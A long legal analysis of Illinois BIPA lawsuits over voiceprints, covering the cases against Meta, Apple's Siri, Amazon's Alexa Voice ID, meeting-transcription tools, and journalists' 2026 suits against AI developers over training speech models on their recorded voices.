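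Delgado had not alleged that Meta identified her by voice, and Illston held that she didn't need to. The judge relied on *Carpenter* and other federal rulings from Illinois, which word the test slightly differently. In *Robinson v. Lake Ventures* (2023), a voiceprint is "data unique to an individual that could be used to identify someone". In *Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy* (2022), which the court later modified, plaintiffs had to allege that collecting the data "made defendant capable of determining their identities". Because only the *Daichendt* test depends on what the company itself can do, the same data could pass one test and fail the other.

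Illston dismissed a separate claim that Meta had illegally profited from voiceprints. Delgado had alleged, among other things, that Meta used the data to improve its machine learning. The judge noted that at least one court had found that merely alleging a company used biometric data to improve its products was not enough. She contrasted this with a case in which Amazon allegedly built photographs of the plaintiffs into a face-recognition product and sold it. Delgado could have rewritten the claim but chose not to.

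The parties next disputed how much Meta had to disclose. Meta had limited its answers to technology that it had "set up" to analyze the voices of Illinois Facebook and Messenger users. It argued that under BIPA it does not matter whether a company could turn recordings into other data and then use that data to identify someone. In January 2025 Illston rejected the limit and required Meta to describe relevant technology whether or not Meta had applied it to Illinois users. She pointed out that the Ninth Circuit had decided *Zellmer* only after examining in detail how Facebook made and used face signatures, and she agreed with Delgado that capability was a "fundamental issue to be explored in discovery".

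Meta then asked for summary judgment. At a hearing on May 15, 2026, Judge Illston said she was inclined to refuse (Atkins, 2026, *Meta Fights Uphill To Nix BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). She denied the motion later that month and unsealed the ruling in June. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, she wrote that the "salient question" was not whether Meta had used Delgado's voice data to identify her, and applied the *Zellmer* rule that "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado had produced evidence that Meta could connect recordings with people through account links and probabilistic matching. Meta had argued that a voiceprint requires enrollment, in which a user deliberately provides a voice sample under their own name. Illston disagreed because a company may have other ways to link a voice to a person.

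The ruling found a factual dispute for a jury to resolve, not that Meta had collected a voiceprint. Accounts of that dispute differ slightly. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) describes it as whether Meta can identify Delgado from the recordings she uploaded, while Kaamel describes it as whether Meta processed her voice in a manner capable of identifying her. The first version could cover a recording that Meta never analyzed, but the second requires Meta to have processed the sound. Illston expressly declined to say at what point a recording becomes a voiceprint.

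In June, Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately so that the Ninth Circuit could decide whether a recording is a voiceprint simply because a company could convert it into a different type of data that, together with other data, could identify the speaker (MLex, *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026). Illston refused in July. In her view, *Zellmer* had "already provided the controlling legal standard" (MLex, *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026). On August 21, 2026, Delgado asked her to certify a class of Illinois residents who had posted a video containing their voice on Facebook or sent an unencrypted audio or video message through Messenger (MLex, *Plaintiff seeks class certification in US case against Meta over voiceprints*, 2026). This definition does not require that Meta ever made a voice profile of anyone.

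### Every request to Siri

The plaintiffs in *Zaluda v. Apple*, an Illinois state court case, apply the capability theory to speech recognition, so they don't need to show that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, identified anyone. They say that whenever someone speaks to Siri, the software that transcribes their words also computes "biometric feature vectors", lists of numbers that could identify the speaker.

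On January 29, 2026, Judge Michael T. Mullen certified a class of all Illinois residents who had used Siri on an Apple device since September 19, 2014. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class*, put the number of Illinois users at 2.6 to 3.9 million. The estimate is based on about 13 million Apple accounts with an Illinois billing address and a former Siri director's testimony that 20% to 30% of device owners turn Siri on.

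Apple argued that its users' experiences differed too much for a single case, because Siri is optional, people activate it in different ways, and Apple changed its speech recognition over the years. Judge Mullen answered that people who never turned Siri on are not in the class, and that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the software computes feature vectors from every request in the same way. Siri's optional features did not matter to this theory, although they might support additional claims. Apple also objected that each person would have to prove membership individually. Mullen replied that members could swear to their use of Siri, and that their statements could be checked against Apple's account and location records.

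Mullen certified the class without ruling that feature vectors are voiceprints, and Apple can still argue at summary judgment or trial that the vectors could not identify anyone. The plaintiffs' broad theory helped them at this stage because a process that treats every user alike suits a class action. A federal court in Illinois had earlier certified a narrower class against Amazon. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), that class covers people for whom Amazon "created a voiceprint", roughly 1.2 million users of Alexa's Voice ID feature, which recognizes who is speaking.

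*Zaluda* may be the most important of these cases for speech developers. Most transcription software computes acoustic features from the audio it receives, as the McDonald's assistant did. If Siri's feature vectors are voiceprints, those of other transcription systems likely are too.

### What a company may add to the data

The rule that BIPA applies to data that could identify someone is incomplete until judges settle what a company may combine with that data. Suppose an ordinary transcription model computes spectral features and then hidden-layer activations from a podcast guest's voice, writes out the words, and deletes everything but the text.

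If judges consider only whether the data itself identifies a speaker, the model's developer has a good defense. Applied strictly, this test would exclude everything, since even a fingerprint on a glass doesn't identify anyone until an examiner compares it with a known print. A more sensible version would cover data that is ready for such a comparison. Speaker embeddings are ready, while spectral features and hidden-layer outputs need a further step. BIPA would then cover voice logins but not plain transcription. It could still cover some training projects, because software that splits recordings by speaker often computes embeddings. A company could apply this test by examining its own software, but it could also avoid the law by stopping one step short of an embedding that it could compute in seconds.

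Judges could instead consider the company's other systems and records, as Illston appears to have done. Two companies running the same transcription model might then have different duties. A small firm with no user accounts and no speaker-recognition software would collect no voiceprints, while a social network with both might collect them from the same interview. This approach fits what the guest probably cares about, which is whether the company can identify them. But BIPA requires consent before collection, and a company may gain the ability to identify speakers afterward. If the small firm bought a speaker-recognition business, features it had saved years earlier might become voiceprints, and it would be too late to get consent before collecting them.

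The broadest reading would count voice data as a voiceprint if any tool that someone could obtain could identify the speaker from it. Because anyone can download an accurate speaker-recognition system, features from even a few seconds of clear speech would often qualify, and nearly every transcription model would collect voiceprints. Mobile phones might too, because they typically compress a call by estimating the caller's spectral envelope dozens of times a second, and the envelope was the more identifying part of the voice in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Legislators had finger scans at grocery stores in mind and are unlikely to have intended the law to reach this far.

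The act's concern with identity theft gives this broad reading some support, because a thief who stole the data could use their own software to analyze it. But the thief could run the same software on a plain recording, so this argument would also make plain recordings voiceprints, contrary to the conclusions of the attorney general's office and the judge in *Rivera*.

Defendants say that the capability rule leads to this result anyway. McDonald's accused Carpenter of trying to "put an end to the use of any voice technology in Illinois", and Meta based its request for an appeal on the fear that any recording could become a voiceprint once its holder owned the right software. Plaintiffs can partly answer this by agreeing that a voicemail nobody has analyzed is not a voiceprint, because there is no measurement to test. That protects companies that only store audio, but it does little for companies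 that transcribe it and nothing for those that train models on it.

Meta's objection is strongest if no identifying measurement has been made yet. In *Zellmer*, the court considered whether face signatures that Facebook had already computed could identify people. If a jury could find a voiceprint in a recording merely because Meta could compute identifying data from it, the law would no longer require a measurement. Evidence that Meta had already processed Delgado's voice into identifying data would avoid this problem.

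Account links raise a similar difficulty, because Meta can usually tell from the account who sent a voice message, without listening to it. The better view is that a recording counts as a voiceprint only if the voice itself helps identify the speaker, with the account supplying the known sample or the name. If the account link were enough, any recording in a customer's file would be a voiceprint, even one that no software could match to the speaker because they had a cold.

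None of these rulings sets a minimum accuracy either, although the software becomes less accurate as the number of possible speakers grows. A company with good records can shorten the list of candidates. In an example from Meta's patent, as described in Illston's 2024 order, a visitor named Jan talks while watching television at her friend Marsha's house, and the system identifies Jan from her voiceprint and her connection to Marsha on the social network. A developer with only millions of hours of unlabeled podcasts has no such records and would find it much harder to name the same voice.

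## Collecting voices from users: notice, consent and damages in Illinois

A company that records its own customers usually knows who many of them are from their accounts, payment details or phone numbers. Those records help a plaintiff argue that the company could identify people from their voices. The company could also have asked these customers for permission, which a developer training on podcasts may have no practical way to do. Several Illinois cases against makers of voice products therefore concern what the company told its users and whether they agreed to it.

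### What a company must do

Under section 15(b) of BIPA, a company must give the speaker written notice and then get a written release before it obtains a voiceprint. The notice must cover the collection, its specific purpose and how long the company will collect, store and use the data. A "legally authorized representative", such as a child's parent, can receive the notice and sign for the speaker.

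An employer may make a written release a condition of the job, so a developer that hires employees to record training data could require them to sign one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, in force since August 2, 2024, added electronic signatures to the act. It defines one as an "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that goes with a record and that a person adopts intending to sign. Tapping "Agree" under a proper notice should qualify. Because the definition includes sounds, a caller who says "I agree" may have signed too. But the notice must still be in writing, so playing a message over the phone is not enough. The company could first text the caller a link to a written notice.

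Section 15(a) requires any private entity that possesses voiceprints to publish a written policy with a retention schedule and guidelines for permanently destroying the data. The company must destroy a voiceprint once it has achieved its initial purpose for collecting it, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. A hotel chain that used voiceprints to verify callers would have to delete a guest's voiceprint when the guest closed their account, even if they had called the week before. If the guest stopped calling or visiting without closing the account, the chain would have three years. The company must also follow its own policy unless a court issues a valid warrant or subpoena.

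These rules suit a voice login better than a training set. If a developer collected voiceprints to train one model, the initial purpose was arguably fulfilled when training ended, but the developer may want to keep the data for the next model. The three-year limit, which runs from a person's last interaction with the developer, is also hard to apply to a podcast guest who never had one.

### Damages per scan and per person

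Section 20 lets a successful claimant recover $1,000 or $5,000 "for each violation". For years it was unclear whether a company that repeatedly took the same measurement committed a single violation or a new one each time.

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), an employee had to scan her fingerprint whenever she used the company's computer system. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises "with every scan or transmission". White Castle had warned that damages could exceed $17 billion. The judges acknowledged the concern, observed that BIPA seems to let a court award less than the full amount, and suggested that the legislature clarify its intent.

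A per-scan rule would be especially harsh for voice products. If a voice assistant unlawfully made a voiceprint from every request, someone who made five requests a day for a year would have 1,825 claims, worth about $1.8 million at the lower rate.

The legislature responded with the August 2024 amendment. If a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method, that person can now recover at most once under section 15(b). A parallel rule limits damages for repeated disclosure to the same recipient. The duties in section 15 did not change.

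The amendment leaves some room for argument about voices. If a company analyzed a person's voice both on a phone line and in an app, that person could argue that these were different methods of collection. A developer that computed speaker embeddings from the same recordings for several successive models would argue that it had collected the same identifier in the same way each time. The developer's argument looks fairly strong if it used the same software each time, and weaker if each model used a new embedding system.

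The amendment also did not state whether it applied to lawsuits already under way. Trial judges in three federal cases held that it did not apply to them. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Illinois, reversed those decisions on April 1, 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*. One plaintiff, truck driver Reginald Clay, alleged that the Union Pacific railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. He could have sought $7.5 million at $5,000 a scan, but the amendment limits his recovery to $5,000 in total.

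In Illinois, a new law that changes people's rights and duties normally applies only to later events, while one that changes procedure or remedies also applies to pending cases. Chief Judge Brennan (2026), in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, treated the amendment as a change to remedies. The legislature put it in section 20, which sets damages, and did not change section 15. The new text also limits how much a person may recover.

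The plaintiffs pointed instead to the amendment's description of repeated collection as "a single violation". They argued that after *Cothron* this turned thousands of violations into one and wiped out millions of dollars of liability. A trial judge in another case had agreed that the number of times a company injured someone was a matter of substance. Brennan answered that *Cothron* had decided when a claim arises, to determine whether the employee had sued in time, and had not interpreted the word "violation" in section 20. The distinction is fine, since Brennan acknowledged that the Illinois judges had sometimes used "claim" and "violation" interchangeably. The better argument for the ruling is probably that damages were always discretionary. If a court never had to award $1,000 per scan, a cap takes away less than the plaintiffs supposed.

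Brennan was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would read an Illinois statute, and that court could still disagree. The prediction does not bind state judges, including the one hearing the class action over Siri.

### Alexa Voice ID

Amazon's dispute with users of its voice assistant, Alexa, shows how much can depend on the wording of a notice. The case began in an Illinois state court in June 2019 and soon moved to federal court in Chicago. According to Legal Newsline, the plaintiffs initially objected that Alexa devices kept recordings of users and of anyone else within range. The case now concerns Voice ID, an optional feature that recognizes which member of a household is speaking.

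To enroll in Voice ID, a user opens the Alexa app and sees a screen explaining that the feature "enables Alexa to learn your voice" and recognize it. The user agrees to the terms of use, authorizes "the creation, use, improvement, and storage" of the Voice ID, and reads several phrases aloud. According to the linked terms, Amazon uses the recordings to create "an acoustic model of your voice characteristics". The plaintiffs say that no prompt told them that Amazon was creating a "voiceprint" or a "biometric identifier".

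Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that any reasonable customer would have understood what was happening. In November 2023 the court refused, though it called the matter "a close call". According to Maatman and Zmick's *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed*, the court reasoned that Amazon had told users that Alexa would learn their voices, but had not specifically told them that it was collecting a voiceprint, "a biometric identifier". A footnote in the order added that a notice need not "parrot the exact language" of the act. Maatman and Zmick object that the court did not explain how else a company could comply.

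Users might understand a plain description better than the word "voiceprint." A notice that read "we will make a mathematical profile of your voice that can identify you" would be hard to misunderstand. But a company that writes its own notice risks years of litigation over whether the wording was close enough to the statute's, so most lawyers would probably advise using the statutory terms. If the company denies making voiceprints, however, a notice that uses those terms could become evidence against it. Maatman and Zmick suggest that companies may prefer to call the data biometric as a precaution.

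Amazon has allegedly used the statutory terms elsewhere. Loevy & Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026), from a separate suit, alleges that documentation for two of Amazon's business products refers to "voiceprints", and that its cloud division's consent terms name BIPA and require business customers to comply with it. If so, Amazon knew how to write such a notice, though this doesn't prove that the Alexa wording was inadequate.

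On November 6, 2025, Judge Franklin Valderrama of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois certified a class in *Gunderson v. Amazon.com* that covers everyone in Illinois whose voiceprint Amazon had created since June 27, 2014. According to the ruling, about 1.18 million Voice ID users had an Illinois billing address between October 2017 and June 2023. Everyone enrolled through materially the same screens, which made the case suitable for a class action.

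Amazon argued that consent depended on what each user had understood. In a survey by its expert, about 87% of respondents concluded from the disclosures that Amazon collected a biometric voiceprint. The plaintiffs replied that the test is how a reasonable person would read the notice, regardless of what individual users believed. Judge Valderrama left the dispute for a later stage. The survey is useful evidence that the disclosures conveyed their main point. But section 15(b) also requires notice of how long the company will keep the data, which the survey result Amazon cited does not address.

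Amazon also denies that Voice ID makes voiceprints, and told the court it would develop that argument at summary judgment. It is therefore arguing both that users knew it was collecting their voiceprints and that it was not collecting them. Defendants can argue in the alternative, but a jury might find it hard to accept both arguments together.

Amazon also argued that people who enrolled knowing the facts had waived their claims. Because of this defense, the judge ruled that one named plaintiff, Michael Gunderson, could not represent the class, though the other two could. Gunderson had enrolled in October 2022, when he was already suing Amazon over Voice ID. Courts have not settled whether waiver is a defense under BIPA. One federal judge in Illinois has held that it is not, while another considered the defense and rejected it on the facts, because the plaintiff had not known of his right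 to written notice.

On March 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit refused to hear an early appeal on certification, according to an October 7, 2026 update to Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025). A mediation in February had ended without a settlement. The parties scheduled a second one for October 29 and had to report to the court by November 5. Neither side appears to have announced a result by early December 2026.

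Even if each of the 1.18 million people in the class recovers only once, total damages exceed a billion dollars. The table multiplies the class size by each of the two statutory sums, under different assumptions about how many times each person can recover.

| Recoveries per person | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One, for collection without consent | $1.18 billion | $5.9 billion |
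| Two, as the plaintiffs counted for enrollment | $2.36 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Three, for collection, profit and disclosure | $3.54 billion | $17.7 billion |

The plaintiffs counted two violations per enrollment, and possibly a few more for each "World Rebuild", an event that affected every class member at once. Valderrama accepted in November 2025 that the violations would be easy to count. Five months later, *Clay* made it likely that each person is entitled to only one recovery for repeated collection through Voice ID. The three-recovery figure assumes that the plaintiffs also prove that Amazon profited from and disclosed voiceprints, and that the court allows a separate award for each. Amazon says its policy is not to sell or share Voice ID information.

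These totals are estimates. The actual class may be larger if people enrolled after June 2023, or smaller if some people with Illinois billing addresses enrolled elsewhere. The judge may also award less than the statutory sum. At $100 a person, for instance, the total would be $118 million.

### Meeting assistants and customer-service lines

Otter.ai, Fireflies, Zoom and Microsoft face BIPA suits over software used in online meetings, which in Microsoft's case is Teams. Walmart faces a similar suit over its customer-service line.

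In an August 2025 complaint, Jasper and Michael Walker allege that Otter's transcription software collected voiceprints from people on video calls without written consent. Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025) reports that their proposed class reaches back five years. Katelin Cruz sued Fireflies that December, after attending a nonprofit group's online meeting where someone used the Fireflies assistant. She cites its "Speaker Recognition" feature, which the company advertises as identifying different speakers. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, she also alleges that Fireflies has no public retention policy.

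These plaintiffs have an advantage over Shannon Carpenter, who sued McDonald's over its drive-through assistant. A meeting tool that labels speakers by voice has to tell voices apart, which a transcription tool need not do. Diarization software typically cuts the recording into short stretches, computes a speaker embedding for each, and groups those with similar embeddings. These embeddings are the kind of measurement that speaker-recognition systems use, so the plaintiffs need not show that some further step could have turned ordinary speech features into such a measurement.

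The companies still have a good defense, because separating "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" within one meeting does not reveal who they are, and the software can delete the embeddings when the meeting ends. Meeting software may not need to compare voices at all, because it often receives each participant's audio separately, with their account name. The defense is weaker when several people share one microphone, or when the tool recognizes someone from an earlier meeting, because it must then have kept something to compare them with.

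Ken Sheldon and Shanaya Grant sued Zoom in California on September 25, 2026, and their suit includes an experiment on this point (Richards, 2026, *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*). The plaintiffs' team recorded a meeting with AI Companion, Zoom's transcription and summary tool. They then gave the audio to Scribe, a Zoom product for software developers, along with short, unlabeled samples of the participants' voices that they had recorded separately. Scribe allegedly matched each sample to that person's speech throughout the meeting.

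If the result is correct, Zoom owns software that can match a speaker to a known sample, which matters under the rule that BIPA applies to data that could identify someone. It is less clear whether AI Companion did this in ordinary meetings. The plaintiffs rely on Zoom's reported statement that Scribe runs on the same technology as its AI features, and on a 2025 Zoom patent that describes storing voiceprints alongside user accounts. As in the *Delgado* case against Meta, the patent may describe something the company never built. Discovery should show whether Zoom kept any voice profiles.

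Walmart customers sued the company in Chicago in August 2026, alleging that AI software on its customer-service line makes a voiceprint of each caller to recognize them later. Robert (2026), in *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers' voice prints*, quotes the recorded message, which tells callers that their voice "may be recorded for business purposes, including fraud prevention". The message states a purpose, but it mentions only recording, and callers hear it rather than read it. If Walmart does make voiceprints, the message alone would probably not satisfy section 15(b). Walmart's online privacy policy acknowledges that the company collects biometric information from people who contact it, but this helps little unless callers saw the policy and signed something.

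Amazon Web Services won the John Hancock call-center case partly because, on the evidence, it had never obtained or stored any biometric data itself, according to FindLaw. Another firm, Pindrop, had allegedly made the voiceprints. Some plaintiffs also never proved that they had gone through voice authentication, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon can't block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed*. The judge declined to block a related suit in Illinois state court. A meeting-tool company that computes voice profiles itself would be in Pindrop's position and could not easily use Amazon's first defense, but its users would still have to prove that the software analyzed their voices.

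### People who never accepted any terms

Usually one person in a meeting turns on the assistant, which then captures everyone else's voice too. Cruz alleges that she never had a Fireflies account or agreed to its terms. In the Zoom plaintiffs' test, guests without accounts reportedly saw only a message that "AI Companion has been turned on". The message did not mention measuring their voices, though guests may have guessed that the software would transcribe what they said.

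Section 15(b) of BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" identifier, so the duty extends beyond customers, and the person whose voice is collected must sign the release. A meeting host has no general power to sign for a guest. Zoom allegedly left consent to meeting hosts, although it had warned investors in its annual reports that failing to get consent could bring class actions. Amazon's cloud terms, as Loevy & Loevy describe them, also put the duty on business customers. Such a contract may determine which company pays for a violation, but it does not replace the speaker's signature. A vendor could reasonably ask hosts to collect releases for it, provided that every speaker signs and the notice covers what the vendor does.

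Amazon tried to exclude people who had not enrolled in Voice ID from the Alexa case. Julia Bloom Stebbins had not enrolled, but she had spoken near a device belonging to Jason Stebbins, who had. She alleged that Amazon took her voiceprint to check whether it matched his. Amazon called her a "total stranger" whom it could not identify. In the 2023 ruling that Maatman and Zmick describe, the court let her claim continue and refused to require any relationship between the company and the speaker, since the act does not mention one.

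Her position has since become more difficult. The Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *Zellmer v. Meta* depended on whether data about a non-user could identify him, and Amazon's "stranger" argument resembles the argument that won there. The certified Alexa class also may not include anyone like her. It covers people for whom Amazon "created a voiceprint", and the 1.18 million figure includes only people who enrolled.

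In 2025 Google agreed to pay $8.75 million to settle Illinois claims over voice and face data connected with students' school accounts. A school may set up a child's account, but the release has to come from the child's legally authorized representative, and the school might not qualify as one. Companies that supply public schools might also argue that they are exempt, because BIPA does not apply to contractors while they work for a "local unit of government". The settlement did not establish whether a school can sign the release or whether the exemption covers these companies.

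Meeting companies could ask every participant for consent before the software begins to analyze the sound, and leave out anyone who declines. They may resist because this would make their products less convenient. Epstein Becker Green also points out that people may go along with a recording because objecting would disrupt the meeting, particularly when the host is their boss. BIPA expressly allows employers to make a release a condition of employment, so such pressure does not necessarily invalidate an employee's consent. That rule does not cover a client or job applicant on the same call.

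### Consent to a service and consent to training

A user who signs a proper release for transcription has not necessarily agreed to let the company train a model on the result. The notice must state the "specific purpose" for which the company will collect, store and use a voiceprint. Alexa's enrollment screen asked users to authorize the "improvement" of their Voice ID. That might cover making Alexa better at recognizing that user, but it is hard to read it as covering a general speech model that Amazon sells to other companies.

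The timing of the decision to train also matters. If a company already planned to train on its users' voiceprints when it collected them, a notice that mentioned only transcription was incomplete. If it decided to do so later, it can argue that its original notice was truthful and that section 15(b) governs collection, not later changes of purpose. The users' better claim would then be under section 15(a), which requires the company to destroy the data once it has achieved its initial purpose. Users could also argue that a training run that computes new identifying measurements from old recordings is itself a new collection, so the company needs a new release.

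If a company's recordings are not voiceprints under any of the tests judges have used so far, BIPA would not stop it from keeping and reusing them, though its contracts and other privacy laws might. The law firm Epstein Becker Green warns that vendors who use meeting recordings for their own purposes, such as training, may break wiretapping laws.

Other laws can make consent much easier to prove. Nicholas Robinson, a Californian, sued Meta under an anti-hacking law, alleging that it had taken his voiceprint when he made a call on Messenger. On September 15, 2026, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case because Robinson had accepted Meta's terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* adds that Robinson had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he signed up for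 an account.

Natalie Delgado's case concerns the same company and app, and is before another judge of the same court. An anti-hacking law mainly concerns whether someone had permission to use a computer or its data, and general terms can give that permission. Delgado sued under BIPA, however, so Meta would need to show a written notice specifically about voiceprints, stating a purpose and period, and a release that she signed before any collection began.

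## Lawsuits over training on public recordings

In May 2026 a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine proposed class actions in federal court in Chicago against Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, NVIDIA, Adobe, Samsung and the speech-synthesis company ElevenLabs. They wanted to test whether BIPA protects people whose recordings are used for training without notice. Someone who enrolls in Alexa Voice ID sees a screen describing it, but a narrator whose audiobook ends up in a training set may never find out.

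### The cases and where they stand

All nine suits allege that the company being sued gathered recordings that anyone could play online, derived voiceprints from them, and used the results to build voice products without the speakers' written releases. By August 21, 2026, the cases were before seven judges, and Apple had asked the court to assign them all to one, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). Unless the court agrees, judges could reach opposite conclusions about very similar complaints.

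In the last week of July, Google and Meta moved to dismiss the voice actors' suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). On October 20, Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* still described the allegations in all nine suits as unproven.

Musicians have brought related cases. Independent artists sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2025. On March 6, 2026, ten musicians and a company sued Google over its music generator, Lyria 3. That case, *Kogon v. Google*, is before Judge Sunil Harjani in Chicago, according to Law360's *Kogon et al v. Google, LLC* (2026). The musicians allege that Google trained Lyria on songs from YouTube and took the singers' voiceprints in the process.

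Google moved to dismiss *Kogon* on June 8, 2026. The brief setting out its defenses (Google, 2026) is a useful guide to the journalists' case against Google because the same two law firms oppose each other in both cases. However, the brief is one side's argument and concerns music, not speech.

### From a broadcast to an alleged voiceprint

Judge April M. Perry is hearing the journalists' case against Google, *Marin v. Alphabet* (Alphabet is Google's parent company), according to Law360's *Marin et al v. Alphabet, Inc. et al* (2026). Plaintiff Carol Marin has reported for Chicago and national television for five decades. The other plaintiffs are the broadcaster Philip Rogers, the investigative podcasters Yohance Lacour, Alison Flowers and Robin Amer, and the audiobook narrators Lindsey Dorcus and Victoria Nassif. Lacour's series *You Didn't See Nothin'* won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024, and Dorcus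 has narrated more than 200 books.

The plaintiffs complain of lost work as well as lost privacy. Human narrators charge $250 to $400 per finished hour, according to Loevy & Loevy, and Google's synthetic voices cost publishers a small fraction of that. Google's NotebookLM also turns written documents into podcast-style audio.

The plaintiffs allege that Google made voiceprints from public audio such as Marin's broadcasts, which are available under her name on the websites of two Chicago television stations, in a nonprofit video archive and on YouTube. They say Google copied recordings like these into its pretraining data. Its SoundStream codec then turned the sound into acoustic tokens, which Google's researchers had described as capturing details such as "speaker characteristics or recording conditions". A model learned to predict the tokens and, the plaintiffs say, stored Marin's vocal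 features in its parameters. Google's products now use those parameters to generate speech.

At the start of the complaint, the plaintiffs state as fact that Google used their voices, but they later plead the decisive steps only on information and belief.

| Alleged fact | Basis in the complaint |
|---|---|
| The plaintiffs' recordings were online under their names | Named archives, stations and podcast platforms |
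| Google pretrained a dialogue model on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech | Google DeepMind's own 2024 account |
| Google's training audio included the plaintiffs' recordings | Information and belief |
| Google's commercial models use the method in its SoundStream and AudioLM papers | Information and belief |
| The models' parameters contain the plaintiffs' voiceprints | Information and belief |
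| Google passed the voiceprints to affiliates and vendors | Information and belief |
| Google's products generate replicas of the plaintiffs' voices | Information and belief |

The plaintiffs support these steps with circumstantial evidence. They cite an April 2024 report in the *New York Times* that Google employees knew OpenAI was taking audio from YouTube to train its models, and that Google did not object because it was "doing the same". They also point out that their recordings are long, clean and mostly of one speaker, which they say Google's technical documents describe as ideal for training. A quality filter would probably keep such recordings if Google had gathered them, but their quality is only weak evidence that Google did gather them.

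The seven plaintiffs propose a class of anyone who spoke on a recording made in Illinois from which Google took a voiceprint for its speech models, including interview guests, witnesses and people who phoned in to radio shows. They expect the class to have hundreds of thousands of members or more. The class period starts in 2014 at the latest. The plaintiffs argue that Google's silence about its data should suspend any deadline for suing.

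### Why the journalists did not sue over copyright

Copyright is the usual basis for lawsuits over AI training, but *Marin* contains no copyright claim. The copyright in a news report or an audiobook often belongs to the broadcaster or publisher, and someone who phones in to a radio show usually has no copyright in the recording. BIPA protects speakers even when someone else owns the recording.

Copyright claims would have had other problems too. Owners of US works must register a copyright before they can sue over it, and in *Kogon* Google asked the judge to dismiss copyright claims by musicians who had no registration when they sued. Copyright also doesn't cover a voice itself, so a model that imitates a narrator without reproducing any recording may not infringe.

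BIPA also has no fair-use defense. US copyright law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and courts weigh factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. AI developers argue that training is fair because a model learns from works without republishing them. A company that took a voiceprint without a written release can't make the equivalent argument under BIPA. It has to show that it took no voiceprint, or that an exemption or another legal bar applies. Google did not raise fair use in its *Kogon* motion even against the copyright claims, probably because judges usually need evidence to decide fair use.

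But the journalists have more to prove than a copyright owner, who must show that a developer copied a recording. A BIPA plaintiff in a training case must in practice show that too, and also that the developer obtained a voiceprint from the recording. The *Kogon* musicians, who claim copyright in their songs, sued under both laws.

### The counts and the money

Five of the nine counts in *Marin* allege violations of BIPA, one for each duty in section 15. Google faced similar BIPA claims in *Kogon*, and its answers there suggest how it may respond in *Marin*.

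| Section of BIPA | The journalists' claim in *Marin* | Google's answer in *Kogon* |
|---|---|---|
| 15(a), retention policy | No public policy covers voiceprints of people who don't use Google's products | No separate argument |
| 15(b), consent | Google took voiceprints without notice or release | Google took no active step to obtain a voiceprint |
| 15(c), profit | Google sells products that it built with voiceprints | The rule covers only trade in the data itself |
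| 15(d), disclosure | Google shared the voiceprints with affiliates and vendors | The plaintiffs name no recipient, process or purpose |
| 15(e), security | Google publishes audio models but guards its other secrets | The plaintiffs describe no industry standard |

Google's narrow reading of the profit rule has some support, since the judge in *Delgado v. Meta* dismissed a claim that Meta had profited by improving its machine learning. The security claim is more unusual. Section 15(e) requires a company to protect biometric data at least as well as its other confidential information, and Loevy & Loevy argue that publishing a model's weights is the opposite of protecting them. They cite as one example Magenta RealTime, a music model with 800 million parameters that Google made available for anyone to download in June 2025. But the plaintiffs allege only that this practice "applies to or will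 be applied to" Google's commercial speech models, so they may not know of any that Google has published.

The other four counts rely on Illinois law on publicity rights, consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. The consumer-fraud count cites Google's privacy policy, which tells users that Google collects biometric information only when they "choose to provide it". The publicity count concerns the commercial use of a person's identity, including their voice, and also relies on a rule in force since January 2025 against distributing unauthorized digital replicas of a person.

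Google raised serious objections to similar publicity claims in *Kogon*. It cited *Huston v. Hearst*, a 2022 Seventh Circuit ruling that a person's identity must help to sell something, not merely appear in a product. It also argued that a digital replica must be a recording that a reasonable person would take for the individual's own voice, and that the musicians had identified no such recording. The journalists would have a stronger case if they had a clip from a Google product that listeners mistake for Marin.

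The *Marin* plaintiffs want a separate award for each BIPA duty they say Google violated. Five awards would come to $5,000 per person for negligence, or $25,000 for intentional or reckless violations. For a class of 200,000 people, the total would be $1 billion to $5 billion. To show recklessness, the plaintiffs cite Google's earlier settlements, including about $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos, and its practice of recording consent from people whose voices it clones. They also want the court to make Google name the sources of its speech data, give up its profits, and destroy or retrain the models.

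### Whether the companies used these recordings

Apple's lawyers object that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", The American Bazaar reports. Google makes much the same point in *Kogon*, saying the musicians' only evidence is that their songs were on YouTube while Google was developing Lyria.

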